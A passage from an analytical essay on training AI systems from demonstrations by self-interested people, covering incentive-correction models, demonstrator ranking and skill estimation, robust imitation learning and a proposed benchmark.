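Much of the opposition was about privacy. Employees feared that the software would capture passwords, credit card details and immigration documents, and the tool could observe them in Gmail. Someone could object on these grounds without fearing for their job. The half-hour pauses in June addressed privacy concerns, and the suspension followed a failure of data security, but neither change helped employees who feared being replaced.

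Some employees feared that the recordings would help build systems to replace them. In August, *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) described a plan to lay off thousands of people, which Meta dropped because its AI wasn't good enough. The plan suggests that this fear was reasonable, though it isn't evidence that Meta intended the recordings for that purpose. We can't tell from the petition how many people signed for this reason, because a signature could express either objection or both.

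The two motives would leave different gaps in the data. An employee worried about privacy would pause the recording to open a bank statement, which would hardly matter to a system learning office work. An employee worried about replacement would have more reason to pause it during the difficult parts of the job. Meta could check its logs to compare which programs people had open just before they paused. It could also promise one group of employees stronger privacy and another job security, then see which promise led more people to take part.

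Holding back would probably have little effect on this programme, because Meta wanted examples of basic actions, such as choosing from a dropdown menu, which one employee can demonstrate about as well as another. For the same reason, an employee who owned their recordings could not expect to sell them for much. A voluntary programme might still produce a skewed sample if the employees whose expertise had the most value to lose were the least likely to join.

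There is no public evidence that any employee distorted the recordings or that the protest made them less useful. Business Standard notes that Meta has not explained how it used the recordings or whether it trained a model on them.

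## How well statistical corrections work

Statistical corrections cannot recover what demonstrators never recorded. When demonstrators did record their work but a private incentive shaped it, engineers can try to correct the data by subtracting the effect of pay, trusting some demonstrators more than others, limiting the influence of bad data, or learning from what happened to the beneficiary instead of copying the demonstrator. Each method needs some way to tell good demonstrations from bad ones. Many methods use skill, consistency or agreement with the majority to do this, but a self-interested professional can have all three.

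### Fitting the pay rule, then removing it

When engineers know how the demonstrators earned their money, they can add pay to the reward function, fit everything together and delete the pay term before the system acts:

demonstrator's reward = value of the action itself + (value of money × pay)

As the taxi meter example showed, this fails if pay is always the same multiple of distance. Other pay rules are more helpful. For example, a bonus that starts at a threshold changes what an action earns from one week to the next, while the worker and the task stay the same.

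In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) tested a rule of this kind in 113 one-teacher village schools in Rajasthan, India. The charity that ran the schools paid teachers in 56 of them a flat 1,000 rupees a month. In the other 57, a pupil photographed the teacher at the start and end of each day with a tamper-proof camera. Those teachers earned 500 rupees for up to 10 days' work in a month and 50 rupees for each further day. They were absent 21% of the time, compared with 42% for teachers on a flat salary.

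A teacher who has worked five days, with only five left in the month, will be paid 500 rupees whether or not they come in. The count restarts the next month, and coming in again helps the teacher reach the threshold. The money at stake therefore varies within one person's records, which lets a model estimate how much that money matters.

Duflo and colleagues modelled teachers as looking ahead to the end of the month and weighing their pay against the value of a day off. They fitted the model only to the teachers with cameras. Then they set the incentive in the model to zero and predicted how often the teachers on a flat salary would come to school.

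The simplest version of the model fit its own data almost exactly, predicting 17.23 days of work a month against an actual 17.16. But it predicted that teachers on a flat salary would work 1.31 days a month, when they actually worked 12.9. This version treated all teachers as valuing a day off equally, and a teacher's reasons for staying home as unrelated from one day to the next. But a sick teacher misses several days in a row and falls below the threshold, so the estimated response to money probably included these continuing absences. A version that allowed for long absences and two types of teacher predicted 12.9 days.

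A close fit to the demonstrations is poor evidence that a model has separated pay from other motives. If an engineer had taken the simplest version of the model, removed pay and had a machine act as a teacher on the remaining motives, it would almost never have gone to school.

The match at 12.9 days is impressive, but several earlier versions of the model had failed the same test. The charity created a stricter test when it changed its pay rule after the researchers had estimated their model. Teachers now earned 700 rupees for up to 12 days and 70 for each further day. Average attendance rose only from 17.16 to 17.39 days, while the preferred versions predicted between 17.8 and 20.2, which was less accurate than predicting no change.

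Even a perfect estimate would not show what the pupils need. The value of a day off in this model combines tiredness, other work, commitment to the children and fear of a reprimand, and attendance records can't separate them. The researchers had to test the children to find out whether they had benefited. After a year, scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher in the schools with cameras than in those without.

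### Sales quotas

Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair used the same approach to redesign pay for a contact lens manufacturer's sales force (Rigoglioso, 2011). Salespeople who had met their quota had a reason to postpone further sales to the next period, and those with no chance of meeting it had a reason to postpone their effort. Misra and Nair fitted a model to each person's sales and simulated other pay plans. At the start of 2009 the company adopted a plan without quotas, and revenue rose by 9%, or about $1 million a month. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, although sales were unlikely to rise by themselves during a recession.

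By contrast, Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir (2013), in *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, studied 348 people who sold durable office products and found that bonuses for meeting quotas made them more productive. Differences between the two companies' rules could explain the conflicting results. The lens manufacturer paid nothing extra above a ceiling and raised the quotas of people who had done well, so its best salespeople had reasons to hold back. The office supplier paid a higher commission above the annual quota and adjusted quotas by group performance. An engineer who recorded only that both companies used quotas would correct at least one data set for the wrong incentive.

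A further difficulty is that the companies could see sales but not how hard salespeople worked. Chung and colleagues point out that Misra and Nair's method works only if salespeople put equal effort into every customer. That was true in the lens data but is unlikely to be true in general.

Chung and colleagues also found a way to estimate how much people care about the future (their discount factor), rather than assuming it as most such models do. In a month when no bonus is due, being close to a quota affects only later pay. A salesperson who works harder in that month because a quota is close must be thinking ahead, and the size of the response shows how much they value later pay. This is useful for inverse reinforcement learning too, since Skalse and Abate proved that a slightly wrong discount factor can badly distort the inferred reward.

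An annotation vendor that pays a weekly bonus for the five-hundredth item could apply the same idea by comparing the same annotator's labels just before and just after that point. A vendor that pays a flat price per item can't make this comparison.

One correction is to model the demonstrators' incentive and then remove it. *Equilibrium Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Ride-hailing Vehicle Network* (2021) takes only the first step. In its model, a driver who finds a passenger receives a reward based on how long the ride takes. The reward had to stay in because the purpose was to simulate drivers. A planner for passengers would also need the second step.

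### Ranking demonstrators

Engineers who don't know the pay rule may still know which demonstrators did better. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, the Hangzhou taxi study, argues that a learner should see bad examples as well as good ones. An expert who always takes the best of three roads reveals nothing about which of the other two is worse, but less skilled drivers do. The algorithm counts how often each driver uses each road and calculates

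score of a driver = sum of (weight of road × how often the driver uses it)

The method chooses the weights so that higher-ranked drivers score higher, with the widest possible gaps between ranks. On an invented grid, the resulting policies did at least 20% better than those of an earlier method that learned only from the expert.

For Hangzhou's real roads, the study had a year of GPS records from 5,000 taxi drivers. It ranked drivers by the share of the day they spent without a passenger, less being better, and took ten drivers for each of three ranks. The learned weights favoured the airport, bus stations and hospitals. They were low for mountain roads, where few people wait for taxis, and for the congested city centre. These results are plausible, but the study reports no numerical test of them.

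The ranking suits the study's goal of building a system that helps drivers find passengers, but it would be wrong for a system that serves riders. Drivers who avoid the mountain roads spend less time without passengers, while anyone who needs a taxi there waits longer.

Slow trips also improve a driver's rank. Suppose a driver takes 20 minutes to find each passenger. If each trip then takes 30 minutes, the taxi is empty 40% of the time. If the driver chooses a slower road and each trip takes 40 minutes, the taxi is empty only 33% of the time, so the driver ranks higher even though every passenger arrives ten minutes later. Detours like those in New York would hardly affect the ranking, because they added only seconds on average.

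The Hangzhou study also tried to learn good navigation from the same drivers. Finding a suitable ranking was "somewhat daunting", because some drivers kept turning out to be in the wrong rank. Removing them greatly improved the results, which were still preliminary. But a driver may fail to fit because the ranking itself is wrong, in which case removing the driver also removes evidence of the error.

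### Going beyond the best demonstration

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, rank individual demonstrations instead of people. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to assign a reward to every moment of a demonstration, so that applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the total rewards reproduces the ranking. Ordinary reinforcement learning then searches for behaviour with a high reward. Because the network learns what makes one demonstration better than another, the search can find behaviour better than the best demonstration in the data.

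Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 ranked demonstrations per game from programs still learning to play. It beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout, it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. In Hero, it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

This could help with taxi trips even if every driver had padded them. If all the recorded trips were one to four miles too long, and someone acting for the traveller ranked the shorter ones higher, T-REX could learn that extra miles are bad and recommend a direct road that no driver took. It therefore doesn't require an honest majority of drivers. But the ranking has to come from someone who shares the traveller's interests. If the taxi company ranked the trips by fare, T-REX could learn to recommend a longer detour than any driver took.

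The tests covered mistaken rankings but not self-interested ones. In a simulated walking task, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring demonstrations at random and found that T-REX tolerated errors in about 15% of pairs. They also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rank videos of the games. The workers ranked 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. A ranker paid on commission would make errors that all favour the same behaviour, and T-REX would learn that behaviour as part of the goal.

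### Estimating who is skilled

Some methods work out whom to trust without any ranking. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, need only a record of who gave which demonstration. Their method, ILEED, treats each person's behaviour as a mixture of the best policy and random choice:

P(action) = skill × P(action under the best policy) + (1 − skill) / number of actions

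ILEED gives each demonstrator a skill level between 0 and 1 that varies with the situation, since one person may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. It adjusts the policy and the skill estimates together to make the recorded actions as likely as possible. In tests on robot control, simple grid worlds and chess endgames, ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings and improved the final reward by 7% on average.

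Under the formula, people depart from the best policy only at random. A driver who regularly takes a profitable detour isn't acting at random, so the driver's consistency counts as skill.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, came closer to the problem of private incentives. Their method, IRLEED, models each demonstrator with their own level of precision and their own deviation from the true reward. They treat the deviation as a mistake about the reward, but a private incentive would enter the model in the same way and cause the same identifiability problem as before. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of the solutions and that they can't guarantee finding it.

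They nevertheless report better results than standard methods on simulated and human data. That is believable where people err in different directions, because the errors roughly cancel and what the demonstrators have in common is a good guess at the true reward. But when all the demonstrators earn more by taking the same detour, their shared behavior also reflects their interest in a higher fare, so it is a less reliable guide to the true reward.

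### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

Robotics researchers often score demonstrations and train only on the best. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) proposed a score, based on the frequencies in a recorded movement, that was meant to be low for smooth movements and high for erratic ones. They tested it on demonstrations by experts, untrained users and older adults at a retirement facility, and reported that robots trained on the selected data succeeded more often.

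Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, worked out what this score measures:

score = (number of time steps)² × average squared distance of the robot's hand from a fixed point

The score doesn't depend on the order of the positions, so a smooth movement gets the same score as a jerky one made of the same positions in a different order. In practice, the score depends on how long a demonstration takes. On one task, the ranking by score had a correlation of 0.999 with the ranking by duration.

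Choosing short demonstrations worked fairly well there because skilled operators were faster. But duration means something different when pay is involved. Preferring short metered taxi trips would favour honest drivers, but if the engineer measured trips in miles, it would also favour some drivers who had sat in a traffic jam to save a mile. Preferring annotations that took less time would favour annotators who rush.

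Xu and colleagues compared many such scores on 300 successful demonstrations by six operators at three skill levels. A robot trained on the shortest half succeeded 76.5% of the time, against 70.7% for a random half and 79.7% for all 300. None of the selections significantly outperformed the full data in any of their main settings, though the results don't rule out small gains. One method that selected for variety kept 75 demonstrations, 51 of them from the least skilled operators. Training on those 75 gave a success rate of 41.7%, against 62.5% for a random 75.

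Two other studies question how researchers judge these scores. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) examines whether the scores find the demonstrations that harm a policy or only those that look unusual. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) notes that researchers usually check the scores against labelled defects, not against the trained policy's performance. Distinguishing harmful demonstrations from unusual ones is important when demonstrators are self-interested, because if most trips include a detour, the direct trip is the unusual one.

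### Resisting corrupted data

Methods from robust statistics make no attempt to explain why some data are bad. They assume only that there isn't too much of it. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) traces its version of this assumption to the statistician Peter Huber, whose model is

data = (1 − ε) × good source + ε × any source at all

Here ε is the share of bad data. Since the bad source can be anything, the model covers spam, faulty sensors and greed alike.

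*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to copying. Its algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random into small batches, measures how badly the current policy predicts each batch compared with a rival policy, and learns from the batch with the middle result. The batches must be small enough that most are clean. If 10% of the actions are bad, the algorithm uses batches of up to three actions, and about 73% of batches of three contain no bad action. On a simulated hopping robot with 20% of the data corrupted, the algorithm performed almost as well as ordinary copying did with clean data. Ordinary copying failed badly on the corrupted data.

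The proof requires that less than half of the data be bad. If eight of ten drivers pad their trips, the method treats the padded trips as good data and the two honest drivers' trips as corruption, so its guarantee limits the honest drivers' influence on the planner.

Researchers have extended this approach to human feedback. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), an adversary sees each honest label and decides whether to flip it. The learner knows an upper limit on the number of flips but not which labels changed. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) covers settings with several learning agents.

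Whether the data can show which answer is better depends on how many labels the adversary may have flipped. Suppose answer A wins 650 of 1,000 comparisons. If the adversary flipped at most 100 labels, A would have won between 550 and 750 with honest labels, so it is the better answer. If the limit is 200, the range widens to between 450 and 850, and A could be the worse answer. A small limit can cover a few dishonest annotators, but not a bonus that tempts everyone. If an engineer sets the limit high enough to cover such a bonus, the data will often be inconclusive, but setting it too low could lead them to trust a false result.

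### Ten drivers, eight of whom detour

An invented example compares several of these methods. Ten drivers each make the same large number of trips and face the familiar detour, worth −1 to the traveller and +1 to a driver who acts on the extra fare. Honest drivers take it 27% of the time and the others 73%. The table gives each method's estimate of the detour's value to the traveller.

| Method | Two of the ten pad their trips | Eight of the ten pad their trips |
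|---|---|---|
| Treat all trips alike | −0.57 | +0.57 |
| Take the median of the ten drivers' values | −1 | +1 |
| Remove the two most unusual drivers | −1 | +1 |
| Estimate each driver's skill (ILEED) | −1 or lower | +1 or higher |
| Estimate each driver's deviation (IRLEED) | −0.55 | +0.55 |

With two dishonest drivers, the median and outlier removal both recover the right answer exactly. With eight, both give a worse answer than no correction because they remove the honest drivers' influence. ILEED rates the eight as highly skilled and concludes that the two honest drivers choose at random. For IRLEED, the table assumes that all estimates start at zero and move in equal steps, and that all drivers are equally precise. Other starting points would give different answers that fit the trips equally well.

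The two columns are mirror images, so an engineer can't determine from the trips alone which one applies. The median also fails when all ten drivers lengthen their trips slightly, because there is then no unusual driver to remove. The strategyproof median described earlier has the same limit.

The more realistic column varies by case. About a third of the metered trips from LaGuardia had a detour of 10% or more, so the median detour was smaller than the mean, and a robust method might help. Among the Chinese medical students who earned more by prescribing more, 58% of prescriptions contained a second medicine, so a majority vote on a typical case would have given the wrong answer.

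If the engineers also had data from flat-fare trips, they could estimate how much the fare influences each driver and subtract that effect. They would need a separate estimate for each driver, because the two honest drivers face the same fare and ignore it. Subtracting the average effect from everyone would make the honest drivers appear to dislike the detour more than they do.

### Training on what happens to the beneficiary

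A learner can also stop asking what demonstrators prefer and look at the results of their actions. In offline reinforcement learning, as Beliaev and colleagues explain, the learner sees a reward for each recorded action as well as the action itself. If the reward measures the beneficiary's outcome, the simplest version of the method is to calculate

value of an action = average outcome for the beneficiary after that action in similar situations

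and recommend the action with the highest value. An honest majority is no longer necessary. When eight of the ten drivers pad their trips, about 361 of every 1,000 trips still take the direct road. If travel times vary by about 8 minutes, as they did in New York, that is enough to estimate the difference in average time between the two roads to within about a minute. The fares would show directly what the detour costs.

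The comparison is fair only if the engineers know what the drivers knew. Suppose the direct road takes 20 minutes on clear days and 40 on jammed ones, the detour always takes 25, and half of all days are jammed. Drivers who listen to the traffic news take the direct road on 90% of clear days and 10% of jammed ones. The recorded trips on the direct road average 22 minutes, so it looks faster than the detour. But if a planner always recommended it, trips would average 30 minutes. Recording the traffic solves this problem, but a driver may have had other reasons that nobody recorded. As with the sepsis system, the learner also can't evaluate an action that the demonstrators hardly ever took.

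The choice of outcome matters as much as the method. Xu and colleagues tested CUPID, which scores a demonstration by how much it contributes to the robot's successes and failures after training. Keeping the highest-scoring three quarters of the demonstrations raised the success rate from 79.7% to 82.0%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the scoring took about 36 hours on a graphics processor. A padded taxi trip would count as a success here because the passenger arrives. The outcome has to include the fare and the travel time, and somebody has to decide how many dollars a saved minute is worth to the passenger.

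The health-risk score described earlier is the clearest evidence that a better target helps. It became much less biased once its target included health as well as costs, though that bias did not come from clinicians' pay.

Demonstrators can manipulate outcomes too if they record them or if their pay depends on them. Duflo and colleagues cite studies in which schools cheated after authorities tied rewards to test scores. In their own experiment, teachers earned money for attendance, and an independent team ran the tests. A company that wants to train on outcomes would do well to use independent records too, for example by asking the recipient of a parcel, instead of the driver, whether it arrived.

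### What a proper benchmark would contain

The economists tested their models on people whose pay demonstrably changed their behaviour, including teachers who stayed at home and salespeople who postponed sales. Their aim was to predict or better manage those people, not to train a machine to serve anyone else. *The Comprehensive Effects of Sales Force Management* presents a later model that also covers hiring and training. It compares the model's predictions with what happened after a real policy change, again to improve management.

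The machine-learning experiments used different kinds of imperfect demonstrations. T-REX learned from partly trained game-playing programs and novice players, ILEED from people of varying skill and simulated demonstrators, and the robust copying method from artificially corrupted data. The operators in *CuraEval* differed in skill. None of these experiments paid people to act against a beneficiary, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well the methods would work when demonstrators profit from doing so.

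A benchmark could fill this gap by randomly assigning people to different pay rules for the same task. One rule would reward what is best for the beneficiary, another would reward something worse, and a third would pay a flat sum. The experiment with Chinese medical students already had this design, with 2,400 prescriptions and a known benefit to the patient for each. Researchers could give a learner only the prescriptions by students who were paid per medicine, apply a correction and measure

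share of the damage repaired = (corrected − uncorrected) / (aligned − uncorrected)

Each term is the average benefit to patients from a trained policy, and "aligned" means the policy trained on students whose pay matched the patient's interest. If the policies reproduced the students' results, the uncorrected one would be worth 4.87 yuan per patient and the aligned one 5.45, so a correction that reached 5.16 would close half the gap. The gap is small, so a benchmark would give clearer results with tasks on which self-interest harms the beneficiary more.

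The tasks should include several kinds of incentive, because a method that corrects for a commission may fail when demonstrators save effort or want to steer the system. Some versions should give the learner the exact pay rule, some a slightly wrong one and some none. Methods described as not needing the beneficiary's outcomes should be tested without them. Every method should be compared with training on all the data and on a random subset of the same size, since those simple alternatives beat many of the selections in *CuraEval*.

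Researchers would have to choose the test procedure in advance, because it can change the result. Xu and colleagues first found that keeping only the shortest three quarters of the demonstrations raised the success rate from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they changed which version of the trained policy they reported, how many trials they ran and the random seed for those trials, the same filtering lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 79.5%.

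Finally, the benchmark should vary the share of self-interested demonstrators from 10% to 100%. When all of them are self-interested, a method with no information about the pay rule, the outcomes or the beneficiary's wishes has no basis for distinguishing the incentive from the goal. If such a method still scored well, the benchmark probably contained a clue to the answer, perhaps because the honest choice was always the shorter one.
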